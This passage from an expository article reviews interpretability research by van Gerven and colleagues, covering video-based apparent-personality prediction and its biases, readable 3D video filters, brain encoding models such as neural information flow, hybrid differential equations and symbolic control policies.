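"Background" in these experiments meant everything outside the face and hair, which often included clothes and hands. In the original split, 83% of the test clips came from videos that also supplied training clips, so a network might recognise a speaker or a room and base its rating on the earlier clip instead of the new one. This could also have inflated the competition scores, although Escalante and colleagues point out that clips from one video show different moments and can look quite dissimilar.

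In *Background Hardly Matters* (2019), Ras, Dotsch and colleagues, including van Gerven, divided the clips again so that no video appeared in more than one set. They trained three networks on the face alone, the background alone, the two combined, and the entire frame. For the background condition, they painted over the face and cropped the picture from the side farther from it. They measured the correlation between predictions and crowd ratings because they had noticed that a network could score well on the competition's measure even when its predictions hardly tracked the ratings.

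Adding the background to the face reduced the correlation in all three networks, significantly in two, although they had expected it to help. The face alone was significantly better than the background alone every time. A network that had previously learned to recognise objects did slightly, but not significantly, better with the entire frame than with the face.

Predictions from the background alone still correlated with the ratings, so it contained some information. Part of that may have come from the speakers' bodies, which the researchers had not removed. Their result is also compatible with the occlusion maps, because it comes from newly trained networks, as in remove-and-retrain, while an existing network may respond to a bookshelf that doesn't help it predict anything.

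### What a first impression is worth

All of these experiments explain predictions of strangers' impressions of a person. Van Gerven and his coauthors wrote in the survey *First Impressions* (2018) that such impressions do not necessarily relate to the person's actual traits. This limitation would remain even if the explanation of the network were perfectly faithful.

In *Psychology Meets Machine Learning*, the book's other chapter on hiring, Liem, Langer and colleagues (2018) use two concepts from psychology that clarify the problem. A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results. It has predictive validity if it correlates with a later outcome, as when a flight-simulator test forecasts how well a pilot will do the job. The organisers' test with 12 participants assessed reliability. The competition could not establish predictive validity because the organisers had no data on job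 performance, and the people in the clips were mostly video bloggers who hadn't applied for a job.

The ratings also differed between groups. Escalante and colleagues found that 56.0% of clips of women had above-average interview scores, compared with 49.5% of clips of men. The share was 53.9% for people whom annotators classed as Caucasian and 44.4% for those they classed as Afro-American. Workers favoured younger women and older men, and the winning system largely reproduced the pattern. These differences alone do not prove that the workers were prejudiced, because the clips may have differed in other ways. But a recruiter who reads that one candidate seemed disagreeable cannot see these group differences.

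Güçlütürk and colleagues blended the faces from the 100 clips that scored highest on each trait, and did the same for the 100 that scored lowest. The high-scoring blends looked more female than the low-scoring ones.

In the later journal version, *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos*, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues state that hiring decisions should not rest on apparent personality. They want the tools to reveal interviewers' biases, not to pre-screen candidates. This position is sensible but fits badly with a competition about "job candidate screening" and with the article's own suggestion that recruiters could benefit from automated screening in the early stages.

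The EU's AI Act now covers such uses. Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, whose rules the EU has postponed. It could be hard to decide whether the ban applies to the winning system, because personality is not an emotion but the system took some of its facial features from a network trained to recognise emotions.

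### Filters that show how they move

Van Gerven and several of the same colleagues also tried an intrinsic method, changing the design of a video network so that people could read some of what it had learned. *Explainable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks by Learning Temporal Transformations* (Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2020) starts from the filter, a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image to detect a pattern. For video, an ordinary 3D network stacks several grids, one for each successive frame, and learns each grid separately, so it is hard to tell from the weights what motion a filter detects.

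In the new design, the network learns only the first grid, $K_1$, and makes each later one by transforming the grid before it:

$$K_{t+1} = f(K_t;\, s, r, t_x, t_y)$$

The four learned numbers for each step are a change of scale $s$, a rotation $r$, and horizontal and vertical shifts $t_x$ and $t_y$. A filter of width $W$ and height $H$ that spans $D$ frames needs $WH + 4(D-1)$ numbers instead of $WHD$, or 65 instead of 245 for a 7-by-7 filter over five frames. Researchers can plot the four numbers to see the motion a filter has learned. One filter had learned to zoom out while moving up and to the left and rotating counterclockwise.

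The researchers built the design into two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet18. They tested both networks on Jester, a set of videos showing 27 hand gestures, and UCF101, which covers 101 human activities.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary 3D accuracy | New design accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Jester | 89.9% | 84.9% |
| ResNet18 | Jester | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| GoogLeNet | UCF101 | 58.7% | 63.7% |
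| ResNet18 | UCF101 | 56.1% | 61.1% |

The new GoogLeNet had about 47% fewer parameters than the ordinary one, and the new ResNet18 about 66% fewer. The design lost 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on gestures, where motion matters most, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain motion. It gained 5 points on UCF101, but there a still frame is often enough to recognise an activity such as skydiving, and the learned transformations were much closer to no motion. The gains also depended on starting with weights from networks already trained on still images. Without those weights, the new GoogLeNet's accuracy on UCF101 was only 33.4%.

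An earlier version outperformed an ordinary 3D network when training data were scarce. Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Factorization of 3D Convolutional Kernels*, tested both on videos they made of handwritten digits, in which each digit moved in its own way. With 10 training videos, the earlier version was right 47.7% of the time and the ordinary network 37.4%. With 5,000, the ordinary network was ahead, at 99.4% to 98.8%. The test suited the earlier version because the digits only shifted, rotated or changed size, which are the transformations its filters can represent.

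The four numbers also describe only how a filter's pattern moves. To identify the patterns themselves, Ras and colleagues generated images to activate particular filters as strongly as possible, but they could not interpret the results. Someone examining a surveillance network built this way might learn that a filter responds to something moving left and growing larger, without knowing whether it is a hand or a face.

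## Network models of the brain and what makes them interpretable

The filters in the 3D video network were easier to read because Ras and colleagues had restricted what each one could learn. Van Gerven and his colleagues have put similar restrictions on network models of the brain, but these models have to work like the brain as well as be readable.

### Encoding and decoding models

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus, while a decoding model infers the stimulus, or something about it, from brain activity. Suppose someone looks at photographs of cats and dogs in a functional MRI scanner, which records changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. The scan gives one signal for each voxel, a small block of tissue. An encoding model would predict each voxel's signal from the photograph, and a decoding model would infer from those signals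 whether the photograph showed a cat or a dog.

Berezutskaya, Saive and colleagues (2022), in *How does artificial intelligence contribute to iEEG research?*, review both kinds of model, mainly for recordings from electrodes placed directly on or in the brain. Van Gerven is one of the authors. In the simplest encoding model, the signal $y_k$ from voxel or electrode $k$ is a weighted sum of stimulus features $x_i$ plus noise:

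$$y_k = \sum_i B_{ik}\,x_i + \epsilon_k$$

A feature might be the amount of vertical edge in one corner of the picture. When researchers choose features by hand, they cannot tell which set best describes a brain region, or how the brain gets from edges to whole objects. Many therefore take their features from the layers of a deep network that has learned to recognise objects. Others train a network to predict brain activity directly.

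Decoding models can show that a brain region contains certain information. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that these models reveal the products of the brain's computation, not the process. A decoder could use signals from the retina to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, because any two pictures produce different patterns there. To show that a region separates cats from dogs in general, researchers must test the decoder on new animals.

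A decoder's weights can also mislead. Suppose voxel A carries a signal about the animal plus some noise, and voxel B carries only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts B from A to cancel the noise, so B gets a large negative weight even though it contains no information about the animal. Someone who read the weights as a map of where the brain stores that information would wrongly include B.

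Van Gerven, Seeliger, Güçlü and Güçlütürk surveyed neural decoding in a 2019 chapter of a book on explainable AI. They found that linear methods could reconstruct simple stimuli from brain activity, but that complex natural stimuli required nonlinear methods, such as deep networks, which are much harder to interpret.

Berezutskaya and colleagues describe the same difficulty for encoding. The ultimate goal is to explain how the brain computes, and a network could predict brain activity very well without doing so. They consider this a particular problem for networks trained directly on brain data, because most existing interpretation tools were developed for networks trained on other tasks. They recommend "guided interpretable designs", including the network's architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, "in the spirit of explainable AI". This is probably the most direct link between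 the two fields in van Gerven's work. In the 2022 field guide's terms, they are recommending intrinsic methods.

### One layer for each brain area

Their main example is neural information flow, a network design that van Gerven had developed with Seeliger, Ambrogioni and colleagues in *End-to-end neural system identification with neural information flow* (2021). Each main layer represents one brain area and predicts the activity of the voxels in that area. Information passes between layers along routes that the researchers choose to resemble those in the brain. The network is trained only to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded scans, not to name objects.

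A layer's output is an array $N[c,t,x,y]$, which records how strongly feature $c$ is present at time $t$ and position $(x,y)$. The model predicts a voxel's signal by multiplying every entry by a weight $U[c,t,x,y]$ and adding up the results. Seeliger and colleagues force these weights to be a product of three factors:

$$U[c,t,x,y] = U_c[c]\times U_t[t]\times U_s[x,y]$$

Suppose a layer has 10 features, 3 time points and a grid of 20 by 20 positions. Each voxel needs $10\times3\times400=12{,}000$ weights without the restriction and $10+3+400=413$ with it. The researchers reduced the number further by building each spatial map from four simple patterns, each a horizontal profile multiplied by a vertical one. Each pattern takes 20 numbers per profile and one for its strength, so the map needs $4\times(20+20+1)=164$ numbers and the voxel needs $10+3+164=177$ in total.

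The factors also have biological meanings. $U_s$ is the voxel's receptive field, the part of the picture it responds to. $U_t$ gives the delay of its blood response, and $U_c$ shows which features drive it. This factorization assumes that a voxel responds to every feature in the same place and with the same delay. A voxel that responded to edges on the left and to motion on the right would violate this assumption.

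To test the design, the researchers scanned one man while he watched 30 episodes of *Doctor Who*, almost 23 hours of video. They trained the model on about 118,000 brain volumes from these scans. They tested it on short films that he had watched more than 20 times, and averaged the scans of each film to reduce noise. The model covered five areas: V1, V2 and V3, which handle early stages of vision; MT, which is sensitive to motion; and FFA, the fusiform face area. Information ran from V1 through V2 to V3, then separately to MT and FFA.

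The model predicted most voxels in every area significantly better than chance. The V1 layer learned detectors for edges at various angles, much like those physiologists had found in real brains. The receptive fields formed an orderly map of the visual field, and its boundaries between V1, V2 and V3 agreed well with those from a separate, conventional mapping session. This is good evidence for the spatial factor, because the network had received no information about where in the picture each voxel should respond.

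In another test, the researchers gave the trained model 45 clips with faces and 45 without. FFA was the only area whose predicted voxel signals differed significantly between the two sets. Since the model had learned from recordings of the real FFA, this result shows that it picked up a known property of the area but doesn't explain why the area has that property.

Other parts of the model were harder to interpret. The researchers generated the moving images that would most excite particular voxels, and the results were plausible for V1 to V3 but difficult to interpret for MT and FFA. At first, the procedure tended to fill the square frame with diagonal bars, because the diagonal is the longest line in a square. The researchers fixed this by retraining the model on videos with a circular border. They also trained the same model five times and compared the V1 features. Even when two runs learned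 very similar features, the maps showing which voxels used them could differ, so neuroscientists should be cautious about interpreting the feature factor from a single run.

Seeliger and colleagues say their example architecture is not biologically plausible, and they present the preferred images as a demonstration rather than a discovery about cognition. The network has no feedback from later areas to earlier ones. Performance levelled off at about 12 hours of data, far more than most experiments collect from one person.

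They also compared training on brain data with the more common approach of using features from a network trained to recognise actions in videos. The two performed similarly, with an advantage for brain data, especially in early and higher visual areas. But for this comparison they let each voxel use whichever layer predicted it best, instead of assigning one layer to each area, so the result does not show how much the one-layer rule affects accuracy.

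### Why good predictions are weak evidence

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against treating a model's significant predictions as evidence that it computes as the brain does, an error they call the single-model-significance fallacy. A significant linear correlation shows that two variables are related, but not that the relationship is a straight line. Similarly, a network's success in predicting V1 activity shows that V1 contains information about the picture, but a quite different network might predict that activity equally well. They recommend testing several models on new stimuli, comparing them statistically, and measuring how much of the predictable variation each one explains.

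The brain may not use the features of even the best model. Suppose a voxel's response is $3f_1+f_2$, where $f_1$ measures horizontal edges and $f_2$ vertical ones. With the features $g_1=f_1+f_2$ and $g_2=f_1-f_2$, the same response is $2g_1+g_2$. Both pairs give identical predictions, so we cannot tell from the scans which pair the brain uses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from good predictions that the brain uses the model's features. Penalties on large weights reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it.

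This criticism applies to the significance tests of neural information flow, but less to its receptive fields, which the researchers checked against a separate measurement. Seeliger and colleagues also propose building rival versions of the model and choosing among them by how much variance they explain. For example, someone could add feedback connections and see whether the predictions improved. That would be closer to what Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend, though the 2021 paper does not compare brain architectures this way.

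### Equations with learned parts

Another approach starts from equations that neuroscientists already understand and has a network learn only what those equations leave out. In *Universal differential equations as a unifying modeling language for neuroscience*, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) describe a range of such models, from those where the modeller writes down the whole equation and estimates a few unknown numbers to those where neural networks supply the whole equation.

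An equation for the voltage across a neuron's membrane is at the readable end:

$$dx = a(m-x)\,dt + b\,dW$$

Here $x$ is the voltage, $m$ is its resting level, $a$ is the rate at which it returns to that level, and $b$ is the size of the random fluctuations $dW$ caused by input from other neurons. If the resting level is −70 millivolts, the voltage is −60 and $a$ is 0.1 per millisecond, the voltage falls by 1 millivolt per millisecond, apart from the noise. Training estimates only $a$, $m$ and $b$, and each has a physical meaning.

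The Kuramoto model describes how rhythms in different neurons or brain regions become synchronised. In its standard form, it treats the units as more alike than they really are, so El-Gazzar and van Gerven add a learned correction $f$. With a single coupling strength $K$ for simplicity, the phase $x_i$ of unit $i$, meaning its position in its cycle, changes according to

$$dx_i = \Big(\omega_i + \frac{K}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(x_j-x_i) + f_i(x)\Big)dt + \text{noise}.$$

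The unit's natural frequency is $\omega_i$. The sine terms pull the unit towards the others, and $f$ is a neural network that accounts for whatever the first two terms miss.

The risk is that $f$ also learns what the known part should explain. Suppose the true coupling strength is 2. Training could settle on $K=1$, with $f$ supplying the other half of the pull. The predictions would be the same, so no amount of data from the same conditions could reveal the mistake. A researcher who read $K$ as the strength of the connections would be wrong by a factor of two, and would wrongly predict the effect of a drug that halved the coupling. The true pull would fall to 1, but halving $K$ would leave a pull of 1.5.

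El-Gazzar and van Gerven list non-identifiability, the general name for this problem, among the difficulties of purely data-driven models, but their hybrid models can have it too. Modellers can penalise large corrections, limit the inputs to $f$, or test the model on data recorded after an intervention. Testing on intervention data is more informative than adding a penalty, because a penalty favours the known equation even where it is wrong.

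El-Gazzar and van Gerven acknowledge mostly practical limitations. The framework still needs to be put into practice in neuroscience, its standard model of noise may be too simple, and training can be slow or computationally demanding. Their method estimates a full probability distribution for the hidden brain states but only single values for the model's parameters. This could affect the result and rules out formal Bayesian comparison of models. They also suggest replacing $f$ with a short formula after training, which would let researchers see what it had learned.

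### Readable control policies

Van Gerven's group has also searched directly for short formulas. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) does this for control problems, such as keeping a chemical reactor at the right temperature. Like Rudin, they prefer a model that is readable from the start over a simpler copy of a black box, partly because copying may lose information.

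Genetic programming begins with a population of random formulas. The computer scores each one on the task, selects the better ones, and produces new formulas by swapping parts between them or making small random changes. It repeats this over many generations. A penalty on length keeps the formulas short. De Vries and colleagues added memory variables, which change over time according to their own evolved equations. This lets a controller estimate quantities it cannot observe, such as speed from a series of positions.

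They compared the best formulas with a black-box neural network on simulated tasks. Scores closer to zero are better, and the numbers in brackets count the operations, variables and constants in each controller.

| Task | Formula without memory | Formula with memory | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an oscillating mass to a target, speed hidden | −903.44 (5) | −63.35 (21) | −72.76 (195) |
| Swing up a two-part pendulum, speeds hidden | −250.0 (1) | −110.23 (12) | −101.47 (191) |
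| Control a reactor's temperature | −1059.31 (9) | −845.33 (27) | −1017.72 (215) |

In three of the seven experiments, the best formula with memory beat the best black box. These are the best results from 20 runs, and the search was unreliable on some tasks. On the reactor, some formulas with memory did significantly worse than any without it. The black box was also still improving there when training stopped, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

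The reactor formula has two memory variables. De Vries and colleagues interpret one as a scaling factor that settles at 2.92 and the other as an estimate of how far the temperature is from its target. We can learn much more from this than from looking at 215 components of a neural network. But even a short formula can take work to understand, and it is not obvious why this one multiplies the scaling factor by the logarithm of the target temperature. These experiments did not use brain data, so they don't show whether the method could find useful equations for neurons.

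### Explaining an AI system and explaining a brain

Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, compare what interpretability means in the two fields. Van Gerven's work also suggests a comparison, but the version below is an inference from his papers, not a claim he makes in them.

When researchers explain a hiring network, they want to understand the network itself. They can inspect every weight, repeat any input and remove any part. Their explanation can be perfectly faithful even if the network is wrong about the candidate. In neuroscience, the network is a model of the brain. A perfectly faithful explanation of a network that predicts V1 would still be misleading about V1 if the network and V1 reached similar outputs in different ways. Researchers can check the explanation against the network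 directly, but they can check the network against the brain only through limited and noisy recordings. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues (2023) add in *On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* that scientists know little about how brain activity evolves or which aspects of it matter.

The difference in access is important, but access does not guarantee understanding. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), including van Gerven, deny that artificial networks are black boxes and call them "transparent boxes with easy access to each unit's activities and connections". This describes what researchers can measure, whereas Berezutskaya and colleagues, also writing with van Gerven in 2022, were concerned with whether anyone could interpret the measurements. The two positions are compatible, but only Berezutskaya and colleagues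 use "black box" in the sense that matters to someone who wants an explanation.

A network may be easier to interpret if its single units have clear meanings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites work suggesting that artificial networks represent information in a more tangled way than brains do, which might make them harder to interpret. Some units are still easy to interpret, such as the edge detectors that neural information flow learned for V1.

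Clearer units would make a network easier to explain, but would not make it a better model of the brain. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that neuroscientists risk "replacing one black box (the brain) with another" if they rely on predictions alone. It calls for research into the mechanisms behind the predictions, grounded in established theories of the brain and mind. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that, on three benchmarks, the match between vision networks and primates has stopped improving, and in some cases has worsened, as the networks have reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may be using different visual strategies from primates, and argue that vision science should develop its own models.

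Doerig and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that better performance on engineering tasks no longer brought better predictions of brain activity. They too concluded that the field needed its own models and measures. Neural information flow partly addresses this, because its training objective comes from the brain rather than from an engineering task. Kriegeskorte and Douglas's point that other models might predict the same scans still applies to it.

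Doerig and colleagues disagree with critics who would abandon networks as brain models because of such failures. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists protect the core of a research programme and revise the assumptions around it. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. If a vision network makes mistakes that people don't, researchers can likewise conclude that it lacks some mechanism and try to add it.

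This is a reasonable way to treat one failed model, but it could be used to excuse any number of them. Doerig and colleagues therefore say that a programme must keep producing new predictions, some of which experiments confirm. In one demanding test they describe, researchers use a network to design images that should strongly activate a chosen neuron or brain area, and then show them to the animal or person. Seeliger and colleagues generated such images for their model's voxels, but did not report showing them to the man in the scanner.
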